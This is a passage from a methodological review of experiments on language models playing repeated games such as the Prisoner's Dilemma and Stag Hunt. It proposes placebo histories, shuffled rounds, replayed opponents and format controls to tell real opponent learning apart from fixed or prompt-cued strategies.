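*The Memory Curse* varies the history window much more widely, over nine lengths from 0 to 80 rounds. Seven open-weight models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a Public Goods Game (in which players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot) and a Trust Game (in which relying on the other player benefits a player only if the other reciprocates). Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 percent chance of continuing after each round, and each setting ran three times. The models were prompted to aim for long-term reward and to reason before choosing.

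Cooperation was lower with an 80-round history window than with a two-round window in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows the percentage of cooperation for five of the 28.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
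| Gemma-3-12B, Public Goods Game | 8.2 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout, Traveler's Dilemma | 35.2 | 0.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 6.9 |

Some of these results rule out a strategy that depends only on the latest round. Llama-4-Scout almost never cooperated in the Traveler's Dilemma when it could see one round and almost always did when it could see two, but a player using such a strategy would have played the same way in both conditions. The window test is uninformative where cooperation stayed at 100 percent, because a record of unbroken cooperation supports the same choice at any length.

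A fixed rule would also produce the falling cooperation rates, so they don't show that the models learn to distrust each other. Suppose a player estimates nothing about its opponent and cooperates only when it can see no defection by that opponent, and the opponent defects by accident in 5 percent of rounds. The player will cooperate in 90 percent of rounds with a two-round window, in 60 percent with a ten-round window and in less than 2 percent with an 80-round window. A player that estimated how often its opponent cooperates would become more confident, as the window grew, that the rate is 95 percent.

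Lengthening the window for both players also changes the opponent each one faces. One arm of the study addresses this by giving players in the same match unequal memories. In the Trust Game, a copy of Llama-4-Scout that saw 80 rounds cooperated 28 percentage points less than its partner, which saw two. In a three-player Public Goods Game, two copies of GPT-OSS-20B that saw 80 rounds cooperated 33 points less than the third copy, which saw two. The player with the short memory was the more cooperative one, so harsher treatment alone doesn't explain why the players with long memories cooperated less. But their prompts contained both more evidence and more text, and either could have caused the gap.

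In another arm, which *The Memory Curse* calls memory sanitization, the models played the Trust Game with a history fixed at 80 rounds, but all except the latest few were invented rounds in which both players cooperated. When only two rounds were real, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, and it recovered less as the number of real rounds rose. The length of the history alone therefore doesn't destroy cooperation.

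The paper concludes that the content of the log is responsible, which seems right, but the content could affect the model's choices in several ways. The invented rounds showed both the opponent and the model cooperating. A model might infer from them that its opponent is trustworthy, apply a rule that counts visible defections, or continue what looks like its own habit of cooperating.

The effect of the log also depends on the rest of the prompt. With 80 rounds in the log, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9 percent of its Trust Game choices when instructed to reason first, and in 100 percent when instructed to give only a decision.

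Even a no-history condition may not isolate the effect of the opponent's moves. A model has nothing to remember in the first round of a match, so it should open the same way whether its history window is zero rounds or one. Gemma-3-12B cooperated in only 2.7 percent of its Prisoner's Dilemma choices with no history. With a one-round window, its average reward was exactly the payoff for mutual cooperation, so it never defected, even in the first round. Something other than the opponent's moves must therefore have differed between the two prompts, and it may explain much of the increase from 2.7 to 100 percent.

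### Why a longer log needs a placebo

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, began without a history of play and then added one. They tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, on five small zero-sum games with hidden information. The games were Kuhn and Leduc poker, which are simplified forms of poker, the bidding game Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, and Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's pieces. Each model played four opponents: one that always bets, one trained by self-play, one that follows a computed near-equilibrium strategy, and one that chooses best replies using Bayes' rule. In Goofspiel and Dark Hex, the last of these used a fixed policy instead.

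At the lowest memory level, a model received only the current hand, the equivalent of a round. The next level added a running summary line, and the highest kept the summary and added a transcript of recent hands. Kingston and colleagues measured the constant-action share, the share of decisions at which a model took the same action in every hand that offered it the same legal actions. A model that bets whenever it may bet or pass, whatever card it holds, has a share of 1. The researchers reasoned that a model that uses its memory should vary its actions more, so its share should fall.

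They call each combination of a model and a game a ladder, and they counted a change only if it exceeded the variation between repeated runs. Two of the 15 ladders started at the floor, so their share could not fall. The share fell in nine of the other 13. With the transcript, OLMo's share in Kuhn poker dropped from 1.00 to 0.29, and Mistral's in Leduc poker from 1.00 to 0.17. OLMo's share in Leduc poker, also among the nine, fell only from 0.74 to 0.73.

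These runs used temperature 0, at which a model always gives its most likely answer. When Kingston and colleagues repeated them at temperature 0.2, which adds a little randomness, only four of the 15 ladders showed the fall.

Temperature 0 can exaggerate the effect of any change to a prompt. Suppose a model without memory gives betting a probability of 51 percent and passing 49 percent. At temperature 0 it bets every time. A transcript that changes from hand to hand may shift these probabilities a couple of points either way, so that the model bets in some hands and passes in others. Its constant-action share then falls to zero, although it has learned nothing about its opponent. At temperature 0.2 its choices would already have varied without the transcript, so adding the transcript would not have lowered the share.

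Kingston and colleagues raise the possibility that any longer prompt might move a model away from a fixed response. They did not run the control that would test this, but they write that the weaker result at temperature 0.2 gives the idea some support. They also looked for more direct evidence of learning by checking whether the models' choices moved closer to the best reply over successive hands. The results were inconclusive for all 30 combinations of model, game and memory level, but the measure also failed to detect adaptation in a program built to adapt, because the program adapted too early.

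Comparing play with and without a history measures two effects together. One is the effect of having a log at all, including the extra text, the layout and the reminder that the game repeats. The other is the effect of what the log records. The missing control is a placebo history, which has the length and format of a real history but no information about the opponent. The difference between no history and the placebo measures the first effect, and the difference between the placebo and the real history measures the second.

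A placebo should give no evidence about how the opponent plays. Random moves are evidence that the opponent plays at random, and the invented cooperation in *The Memory Curse* is evidence of a cooperative opponent. One option is to keep the round numbers and the model's own moves but enter "not recorded" for each of the opponent's. Another is to use a log of a match between two other players, although it might suggest a strategy by example. At temperature 0, the placebo should also change from hand to hand as much as a real transcript does, because a fixed block of filler of the same length couldn't make the model switch back and forth between nearly tied choices.

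### Editing the log in the middle of a match

Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues edited the log of play partway through matches in their 2026 workshop paper, *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Four models from OpenAI and Google played 20-round matches against an opponent that always defected, in 48 runs. The prompt included the history in half of the runs. Independently of this, in half of the runs the models were asked to write reflections, which stayed in their later prompts. Every run had four arms: an unedited control, one that deleted the opponent's defections from the log, and two that cut the log to the last three or seven rounds. The edits took effect at round 14, counting from zero.

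The table shows how far cooperation changed, in percentage points, between the 14 rounds before the edit and the six after it.

| Arm | All runs | Difference from control | Runs with history in the prompt | Runs without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −5.36 | | −10.02 | −0.69 |
| Defections deleted | −5.06 | +0.30 | −4.17 | −5.95 |
| Last 3 rounds only | −4.37 | +0.99 | −7.04 | −1.69 |
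| Last 7 rounds only | −7.04 | −1.68 | −9.23 | −4.86 |

In the experiment by Monoli and colleagues, cooperation fell slightly less when the defections were deleted from the history than in the control arm, where nobody edited anything. The difference was 0.30 percentage points, or less than one of the 288 choices in each arm after the edit. This result does not support their conclusion that erasing the evidence of defection deepened the collapse of cooperation.

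The runs without history show roughly how much the arms differ by chance. The models in those runs had no log to delete, so all four arms were the same experiment. Even so, their changes ranged from −0.69 to −5.95 points, and deletion appeared to reduce cooperation by 5.26 points relative to the control. In the runs with history, deletion appeared to increase cooperation by 5.85 points. That could be a real effect, and it is in the direction we would expect if the model responds to the log, but chance alone produced a difference nearly as large in the runs without history.

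Most of the fall in cooperation in the runs with history comes from the opening round, when every model cooperated. Hardly any did in the next round, after the opponent had defected once. Cooperation averaged 16.8 percent over the 14 rounds before the edit, but 10.4 percent without the opening round. That difference of 6.4 points accounts for most of the average fall of 7.6 points across the four arms. Comparing the arms only after the edit, or leaving out the first few rounds, would remove the opening round's effect.

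A larger sample would have reduced the noise, but the design would still have had trouble detecting updating. The last three or seven rounds, like the full log, contained only defections, so neither a player following a reactive rule nor one updating its beliefs had any reason to respond to the shorter windows. Deleting the defections was a stronger intervention. Because this opponent had only defected, the deletion emptied the log and should have returned both kinds of player to their opening move, which was to cooperate. However, the edit left the reflections in place, so a model that had written that its opponent always defects could still read that remark. Monoli and colleagues similarly attribute the continued defection to the models' own earlier text. To remove the evidence, an experimenter has to delete every copy of it, including the model's paraphrases.

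Monoli and colleagues also report how often each move followed each other move. Before the edit, models defected again 92 percent of the time after defecting, and cooperated again 60 percent of the time after cooperating. They interpret the 92 percent as the rate at which the models retaliated after the opponent defected. But the earlier move in each pair must have been the model's own, because the table counts 650 transitions that begin with cooperation and this opponent never cooperated.

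Every round after the first follows a defection by the opponent, so the true rate of cooperation after a defection is the rate across all of those rounds. Before the edit, it is about 22 percent, compared with the 8 percent that the paper calls forgiveness. In half of the runs, the model could not see the defection that it was said to forgive.

The table also doesn't prove that the models' own last moves influenced them, because it pools four models with very different habits. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 46 percent of rounds before the edit and Gemini 3 Flash in 4 percent. Even if each model had chosen independently in every round at its own average rate, the pooled table would show cooperation after 40 percent of cooperative moves and only 21 percent of defections, because the more cooperative models would have made most of the cooperative moves. The actual gap is wider, so there may be some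 influence, but measuring it would require separate tables for each model and condition.

### Responding to one's own moves

A history of play records the model's own moves as well as its opponent's, and the model may respond to either. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) studied how a model's own moves influence its later choices, using a task with no opponent and no payoffs. The prompt told the model to choose one of two letters with a stated probability and otherwise choose the other. Each model made ten such decisions in a row, either with a list of its earlier choices or, in a control condition, without one.

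When the stated probability was one half and the models could see their earlier choices, five of the six switched letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 percent of the time. The sixth, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, switched 41 percent of the time. Independent coin flips would switch half the time. Seeing earlier choices also changed how often the models chose each letter. GPT-6 Luna chose the letter named first in the instruction 94 percent of the time without seeing its earlier choices and 55 percent when it saw them, and Gemma 4's share fell from 74 to 50 percent. All 48 sequences in which Gemma 4 saw its earlier choices contained exactly five of each letter, which would happen in about 12 of 48 sequences of coin flips.

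Two models also used the record to fill quotas. When told to choose a letter with a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent draws would produce about 12 such sequences. The history changed these models' choices considerably, even though there was no opponent to learn about.

Alternating is a natural response to an instruction to choose two options equally often. In another game, such as a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma, the same models might not alternate, and might even repeat their choices. The size and direction of the effect probably depend on the prompt, so an experimenter has to measure it in the game under study rather than rely on a correction from Foster.

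In an ordinary match against tit-for-tat, a model that alternates between cooperation (C) and defection (D) because of its own past moves can appear to be responding to its opponent.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating model | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D | C |

Tit-for-tat's previous move is always the model's own move from two rounds earlier. If the model's moves repeat every two rounds, they therefore match the opponent's previous move from round 3 on. The model's conditional response rates would look almost exactly like those of a player that copies its opponent, even though its moves don't depend on what the opponent does.

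Hiding each player's moves separately would help distinguish a model that alternates out of habit from one that learns about its opponent. At a given round, an experimenter could send the frozen model four versions of the same log: one with both players' moves, one with only the model's, one with only the opponent's, and one with neither, with missing moves marked "not recorded". The alternating model would change its behaviour when its own moves were hidden, but not when the opponent's were. A model that learns about its opponent would react only to the loss of the opponent's moves, provided that those moves don't depend on its own. If they do, the model needs both players' moves to interpret the opponent's behaviour. For example, cooperation straight after the model has defected is evidence against tit-for-tat, while cooperation after the model has cooperated is not, and a model that can't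 see its own moves can't tell these cases apart. The comparison is therefore easiest to interpret with an opponent that ignores what the model does.

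## Reordering and replacing the opponent's moves

An experimenter can also keep the history at full length and change what it records. This keeps the prompt's size and layout the same in every condition, so a longer prompt or a missing log can't explain a change in the model's choices. Four such edits are useful: shuffling the rounds, substituting the opponent's moves from another match, changing a single past move, and comparing histories that begin differently but end with an identical round. Few if any published studies have shuffled the rounds or flipped one move in a language model's record of a game like the Stag Hunt or the Prisoner's Dilemma, so most of the predictions have to come from worked examples.

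### The precedent in research on in-context learning

The edits resemble those in earlier experiments on how language models use labelled examples. A prompt might contain sixteen film reviews, each marked positive or negative, followed by an unmarked one for the model to label. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones, and accuracy on many classification tasks barely fell. The examples seemed to help in other ways, such as showing which labels were available and what kind of text to expect.

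Jane Pan and colleagues, in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), then separated task recognition, in which a model identifies a familiar task from the examples and applies what it already knows, from task learning, in which it picks up a new link between inputs and labels. They tested recognition by giving the model random labels, which left it no link to learn. They tested learning by renaming the correct labels as arbitrary symbols, so the model had to learn the link from the examples. With larger models and more examples, task learning improved much more than recognition.

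Other work found limits to the original result. Kang Min Yoo and colleagues found in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) that the damage from wrong labels varied with the set-up. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels and found that large models tended to follow the reversed labels, while small ones relied on what they had learned in pretraining.

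A cued strategy is roughly the counterpart of task recognition, and opponent updating of task learning. The analogy is imperfect, because a random label is simply wrong, whereas random moves are good evidence that the opponent plays at random. The order of the reviews also means nothing, but the order of the rounds can be the most informative thing about an opponent. (The random option labels in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* serve a different purpose, which is to stop a preference for one label from looking like a strategy.)

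### What each edit should change

The predictions in the table assume an opponent whose moves are independent draws, as in the Stag Hunt example.

| Edit | What stays the same | Constant play | Copies last move | Updating player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the rounds | length and number of each move | no change | changes if a different move now comes last | no change |
| Replay the opponent's moves from another match | those moves and their order | no change | same reply to the same move | changes only if it considers opponents that respond to it |
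| Change one early move | every other round | no change | no change | changes if the move tips its estimate |
| Same last round, different earlier rounds | length and last round | no change | no change | changes if the earlier rounds favour different types |

### Shuffling the rounds

If the history is eight stags followed by a hare, moving the hare to round 1 leaves the odds in favour of the steady type at 937 to 1, so the updating player hunts stag either way. The copier switches from hare to stag. Choosing the new order deliberately is better than shuffling at random, because only one of the nine possible orders ends in a hare. If the original history had ended in a stag, a random shuffle would have an eight-in-nine chance of leaving the copier's choice unchanged.

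A model that ignores the order of its opponent's moves may not be updating on them. Shuffling has no effect on a player that always hunts hare, on one that hunts stag until it sees its first hare, or on one that follows the seven-of-nine rule. The experimenter also has to change the number of stag and hare moves and check whether the model's choices change with it.

A model that responds to the order of moves may be updating its estimate of the opponent's type rather than copying the last move. Suppose the updating player assigns a 10 percent chance to its opponent switching type after each round, so recent rounds count for more. After eight stags and a final hare, it expects stag with probability 0.58 and hunts hare. If the hare comes in round 1 instead, it expects stag with probability 0.81 and hunts stag. The copier makes the same two choices. The players differ after eight hares and a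 final stag. The copier then hunts stag, while the updating player expects stag with probability 0.49 and hunts hare. Stating in the prompt that the opponent keeps one rule for the whole match would reduce the ambiguity, if the model treats that statement as true.

Shuffling has nearly the opposite effect when the opponent alternates. Suppose the opponent has alternated for ten rounds, starting with stag. The updating player began with three equally likely types: steady, flighty and strictly alternating. It is now 99.9 percent sure the opponent is alternating, so it hunts stag in round 11. The experimenter then shuffles the first nine rounds and leaves the final hare in place. Only one of the 126 possible orders preserves the alternation. After any other order, the updating player rules out alternation, becomes about 99 percent sure the opponent is flighty and hunts hare. It changes its move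 because the shuffle destroyed real evidence. The copier hunts hare both times because the final move is the same.

An opponent that retaliates causes a further difficulty. The table shows six rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, in their original order and in reverse. The model's own moves happen to be the same in both orders.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
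| Model, either order | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| Tit-for-tat, original order | C | C | D | C | C | D |
| Tit-for-tat, reversed order | D | C | C | D | C | C |

In the original record, every reply from round 2 on repeats the model's previous move. In the reversed record, three of the five replies don't, and the opponent opens by defecting, which tit-for-tat never does. An updating player might start out thinking the opponent is equally likely to be playing tit-for-tat or cooperating at random two-thirds of the time. After the original record, it is 98 percent sure of tit-for-tat, so it cooperates if many rounds probably remain. The reversed record rules out tit-for-tat, so it defects. The copier instead switches from defection to cooperation when the record is reversed.

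The updating player draws the right conclusion from the reversed record, but tit-for-tat could never have produced that record. To avoid this, the experimenter can limit the reordering to sequences that the opponent's rule could have generated. Shuffling the opponent's moves separately from the model's needs even more care, because it changes which moves are paired in each round, so the points in the log have to change too.

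### Replaying moves from another match

In a replay, the model makes its own choices, but the opponent's moves come from an earlier match and don't respond to those choices. Psychologists call this a yoked control. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses one to study training. One copy of a model gets rewards that depend on its answers, and a second copy gets the same rewards in the same order whatever it answers. Another version also fixes the answers in advance, so both copies give the same ones. Because training changes the models' weights, the study doesn't show what a frozen model can infer, but the design would also work in a game.

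Suppose one copy of a model plays a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, and a second copy then faces tit-for-tat's recorded moves. A copier will follow the same rule in both games. An updating player that considers responsive opponents should notice that the recorded moves don't depend on its own, and should start defecting. It can notice this only if its own moves vary. If the second copy cooperates or defects at random with equal probability, the chance that all nine recorded moves after the first match tit-for-tat's replies to it is 1 in 512. If both copies always cooperate, the recorded moves are the same ones a live tit-for-tat would play, so the comparison can't distinguish a copier from an updating player.

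Sometimes a replayed opponent has to answer a move that the original match didn't contain. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) faces this problem when it tests versions of a bargaining agent on logged opponents. Each opponent repeats its logged offers. The study assumes that an opponent accepts any offer above some fixed share of the pot, so one that accepted 40 percent in the log would also accept 45. When the log doesn't determine a reply in this way, a statistical model fitted to many games supplies it. The log determined 81 to 100 percent of the opponents' decisions for the final version of the agent, but only 34 to 77 percent for some other versions. The more an agent departs from the logged play, the more its result depends on the fitted model, and the reported confidence intervals do not include that model's errors.

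Experimenters can avoid the problem by replaying a complete history and asking only for a prediction. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) did this with a two-option game of hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wins by matching the hider's choice. Every model saw the same recorded matches, so none received easier evidence because of how it had played. After training on recommended moves, one version of Qwen2.5-7B earned more against its training opponent in live play, but its estimates of the opponent's next move on six recorded matches had a mean squared error of 0.131, higher than the 0.052 for answering 50 percent every time.

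Xie and colleagues also shuffled belief information rather than rounds, giving a model trained by reinforcement learning either the true or the shuffled version. The true version did not clearly improve the model's predictions, although some of its choices changed. A model's moves may therefore change after a shuffle even if the model cannot use the information that the shuffle destroyed.

### Changing one past move

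Changing one of the opponent's moves can distinguish an updating player from a copier in both directions. Suppose the opponent has played stag, hare, stag, stag, hare, stag.

| History | Odds on the steady type | Updating player | Copies last move | Stag until first hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.7 to 1 | hare | stag | hare |
| Round 2 changed to stag | 35 to 1 | stag | stag | hare |
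| Round 6 changed to hare | 1 to 13 | hare | hare | hare |

Changing round 2 affects only the updating player, and changing round 6 affects only the copier. Changing the hare in round 5 instead of round 2 should make no difference to the updating player, because turning any hare into a stag multiplies the odds by 21. An experimenter can repeat the edit at every position and plot its effect on the model's choice. For this updating player, the effect is the same at every position. For the copier, it is zero except in the last round, and for a player that expects its opponent to change, it is larger in recent rounds.

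The edit must also correct the points recorded for that round. If the model hunted stag, changing the opponent's hare to a stag raises the model's payoff from 0 to 4. If the model hunted hare, it earns 3 either way, so editing only those rounds changes the evidence about the opponent without changing the model's recorded earnings. This could provide a further test, because a player that updates its beliefs about the opponent should respond to these edits, while one that learns only from its own earnings should not.

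If the opponent reacts to the model's moves, changing one of the opponent's moves can break the opponent's rule, just as shuffling can. If an experimenter changes tit-for-tat's move to a defection after the model has cooperated, a player that is learning about its opponent may reasonably conclude that the opponent makes mistakes or isn't playing tit-for-tat. The model's later moves also stay in the log, although they were replies to the original move.

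Small effects are easy to confuse with the model's randomness. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) handles this well in a social-deduction game, in which players with hidden roles talk and vote. It saves the state of thirty games at the start of each day and replays the day with one speaker's language rewritten. It also replays each day twice without edits to measure how much play varies by chance, since the model, deepseek-chat, can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0.

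In a two-option game, detecting a small effect takes many hundreds of calls to the model. Suppose the model chooses each option about half the time and the experimenter sends each version of the history 100 times. Chance alone will often produce a difference of 10 percentage points between versions, and only differences above about 14 points would be unusual.

Another experiment edits the model's reasoning instead of the opponent's moves. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube describe one example from round 14 of a match against always-cooperate. The model wrote that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds. Removing that sentence changed its later predictions about the opponent, which suggests that its written interpretation of the log of moves affected them. But the log stayed in the prompt, so the example doesn't show which recorded moves mattered.

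### Matching the last round

A copier should make the same choice after two histories that end with the same move, even if the earlier moves differ. Some such pairs rule out more alternatives than others. An updating player hunts stag after nine stags and hare after eight hares followed by a stag, but so does a player that hunts stag until it sees its first hare. A better pair is a hare followed by eight stags, and eight hares followed by a stag. The updating player still changes its choice, while the other player hunts hare both times. Neither pair distinguishes updating from the seven-of-nine rule, and doing that still requires changing the payoffs.

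The experimenter can also match the last two rounds, or the last five, and see when the difference in the model's choices disappears. Like a window test, this shows how many recent rounds the model's rule uses, but it keeps the prompt the same length.

*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, an experiment with people at the University of Trento, addressed the same distinction more directly by varying what one player saw. In games with 58 participants, that player saw how often their opponent had chosen each action overall. In games with another 54, the player saw only the opponent's last action and so had to rely on the last round, whatever they would have done with more information.

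Among language-model studies, *The Memory Curse* probably comes closest to last-round matching. When it keeps only the latest two rounds real and fills the earlier ones with invented cooperation, the edited and unedited logs end with the same two rounds at the first choice after the edit. As play continues, the more cooperative players produce more cooperative rounds, so the recent rounds no longer match. Comparing only the first choice would avoid this problem. A cleaner version would also leave the model's own moves unedited.

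### Fixed and shuffled partners

Shuffling the partners instead of the rounds tests whether a model treats the log as information about one particular player. The model sees the same moves in two prompts, one attributing them to a single partner and the other to a different partner each round. A copier replies identically to both. An updating player may reply differently when the partners change, because the moves of former partners are at most evidence about the group that the next partner comes from, and a new partner won't be there in the next round to return a favour.

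In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared fixed and shuffled partners over 100 rounds, using five open models that had about 7 or 8 billion parameters or were similarly small. The models chose between the colours blue and yellow, and the prompt never named the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player scored 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 4 and a lone cooperator 0.

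With these payoffs, a player's score equals the number of times it defected plus three times the number of times its partner cooperated. The published scores and cooperation rates are therefore enough to calculate how often each model's partner cooperated. The table gives the results for the three models with exact figures.

| Player | Cooperation, fixed partner | Cooperation, shuffled partners | Partner's cooperation, fixed | Partner's cooperation, shuffled |
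|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 28% | 50% | 35% | 66% |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% | 94% | 86% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% | 56.1% | 28.5% |

People cooperated much less when their partners changed, whereas Phi and Llama cooperated more and the other models stayed highly cooperative. Gao and Raffo infer that several models have a strong default tendency to cooperate. This fits the results for Falcon, Gemma and Qwen, but Qwen's partners never defected, so its results don't show how it would have treated an uncooperative partner.

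The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing partners. In the shuffled condition, the instructions also said that the opponent would change, the prompt left out the history with each partner, and the other player was an agent without memory. Any of these differences could explain why Phi's cooperation rose from 28 to 50 percent. With a fixed partner, Phi had a record showing that the other player cooperated only about a third of the time, and either copying those moves or updating on them could have lowered its own cooperation. With shuffled partners, it had no such record. The figures also seem to come from a single 100-round run for each model and condition, and Gao and Raffo suggest independent repetitions as future work.

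The wording of the fixed-partner prompt may also have weakened the effect of the history. The prompt described the log as for reference only and told the model that it was a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy.

The human figures come from *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022), which has a cleaner design on this point. In Brussels, 92 people played with a fixed partner and 96 with changing partners. Both groups saw the actions from the previous round, even when the partner had changed since. Afterwards, 80 percent of the first group and 52 percent of the second said that the other player's previous move had influenced them. These are only self-reports, but we would expect this difference if people pay more attention to a move when they will meet the same player again.

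Players also differed widely around the 56.1 percent average. Montero-Porras and colleagues sorted the fixed-partner players into three groups: 30 who mostly experienced mutual cooperation, 30 who mostly experienced mutual defection, and 32 with mixed experiences. A model that cooperated in 56 percent of rounds would match the human average but would not resemble many of the players.

Gao and Raffo's colour labels also follow *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), in which Grujić, Fosco and colleagues had 169 volunteers play a spatial version of the game. Players who had just defected rarely cooperated in the next round, whatever the others had done. Grujić and colleagues suggest that these players may have followed a noisy version of grim trigger, or gradually learned to defect. Records of human play can evidently be as ambiguous as those of language models.

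For a frozen model, a cleaner test would pair the same log with each description of the partner. The description alone might cue a way of playing, so the experimenter should also try both descriptions with an empty log. If the description changes the model's play more when the log contains moves, the model is treating those moves differently depending on whose they are.

### Changing only the format

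Any edit to a history might affect a model just because the text looks different, so experimenters need to know how much the format matters by itself. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested this in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They presented the history as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics such as cooperation rates, total points and the number of times each outcome had occurred. A reader could calculate these statistics from the history, so they add no evidence. A player that extracts the same information from every version should play the same way each time, whether it follows a fixed rule or learns from the opponent's moves.

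Each condition had 30 runs. The table shows, in percentage points, the largest difference in cooperation between any two history formats. For comparison, it also shows the largest effect of changing the layout of a short description of the player's character.

| Model | History format, against a copy of itself | History format, against scripted opponents | Character description, against a copy of itself |
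|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 | 11.4 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 | 2.7 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 7.7 |

In matches between copies, only GPT-5.2's response to the history format was statistically distinguishable from chance, although Gemini's difference was larger. The figures for scripted opponents average the size of the change over four opponents and ignore its direction, so random variation inflates them somewhat. Even so, adding statistics to a history written in sentences changed Claude's cooperation by an average of 11.4 points against scripted opponents, but by only 2.3 points against a copy of itself. Experimenters should therefore test the effect of format with the same opponents they use in the main experiment. If shuffling the rounds changes a model's cooperation by less than a harmless change of format does, the shuffle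 is weak evidence that the order matters.

The opening prompt had a much larger effect. Its character description contained instructions to maximise long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 percent of rounds when the instructions were in prose and in 23.0 percent when almost the same instructions were in a bulleted list. As with the rescaled payoffs in Huynh and colleagues' study, the difference must have begun with the prompt.

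Some format effects may still reflect learning about the opponent. Summary statistics, for example, could help a model that counts badly but can use counts it is given. Its choices should then move towards the best reply to each opponent, rather than towards cooperation or defection in general. Formatting can also affect how moves are recorded. Ye and colleagues recorded a defection whenever a model twice failed to give a readable answer, so a confusing format could make a model look less cooperative.

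Some changes that look like formatting also change the information the model gets. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tested eight kinds of history in a game where players choose routes through a network and travel more slowly when others choose the same roads. Play was more stable and closer to equilibrium when models saw a summary instead of the full chat, their regrets instead of their payoffs, and only their own past choices. But regrets show how much better the best route would have been, which payoffs don't, and hiding the other players' choices removes evidence about them. Comparing the summary with the full chat is closest to a pure format check, but the full chat also contained the model's earlier replies, including its reasoning. A stricter check would include those replies in both versions or neither.

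## Unfamiliar opponents and opponents that change mid-match

An experimenter can change the opponent instead of editing the record of its moves. A player that learns about its opponent should find a good reply to a rule it has never met, and change that reply if the rule changes during the match. A model following a strategy set by the prompt will do well only if that strategy happens to suit the opponent. This comparison needs unfamiliar opponents, but most studies have used famous ones.

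### Why famous opponents are weak tests

Training text probably covers tit-for-tat, grim trigger and how to play against them. The usual advice is to cooperate, and to defect only in a round known to be the last. A model that has learned this advice can follow it from round 1 without identifying its opponent. Even obscure strategies may be familiar. The 240 classical strategies in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* come from a public collection, so training text probably includes descriptions or code for many of them.

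Hiding the names helps only a little. Das and Dube withheld the game's name and the opponent's type, and hypothesised that the model would then have to work out for itself what the opponent was like. But they kept the standard payoffs and used famous opponents.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses 13 Prisoner's Dilemma strategies from the game theory literature, including a "mirror" and an "anti-mirror" alongside the usual ones. The study sorts models by how often they cooperated after the opponent cooperated and after it defected.

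| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | anti-reciprocal |

These rates pool all the opponents, so they can make a player that updates look like one that copies. The mix of opponents also differed between models, because the frontier models met only scripted players while the smaller models also played each other. The labels are somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4.1 forgave fewer defections than Gemini 3 Pro, yet only Gemini is labelled a grudge-holder. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect straight after a defection, and they differ only in what they do once the opponent cooperates again.

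A better test with the same opponents could compare how a model plays against tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. Cooperation works better against the first and defection against the second, so a model that has learned which one it faces should play differently against each. However, the frontier models played each opponent only once per game, which is too few matches to compare their play against individual opponents.

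### What makes an opponent held out

An opponent may be new to the model, because its rule is unlikely to appear in training text. It may also be new to the agent under test, because the developers did not use it while training the model, writing the prompt or choosing the settings. Researchers can describe either kind as held out, but one does not imply the other. If developers leave tit-for-tat out of an agent's development, the model's training text will still have included descriptions of it. A newly invented rule is no longer a fair test of an agent once the developers have tuned the prompt against it.

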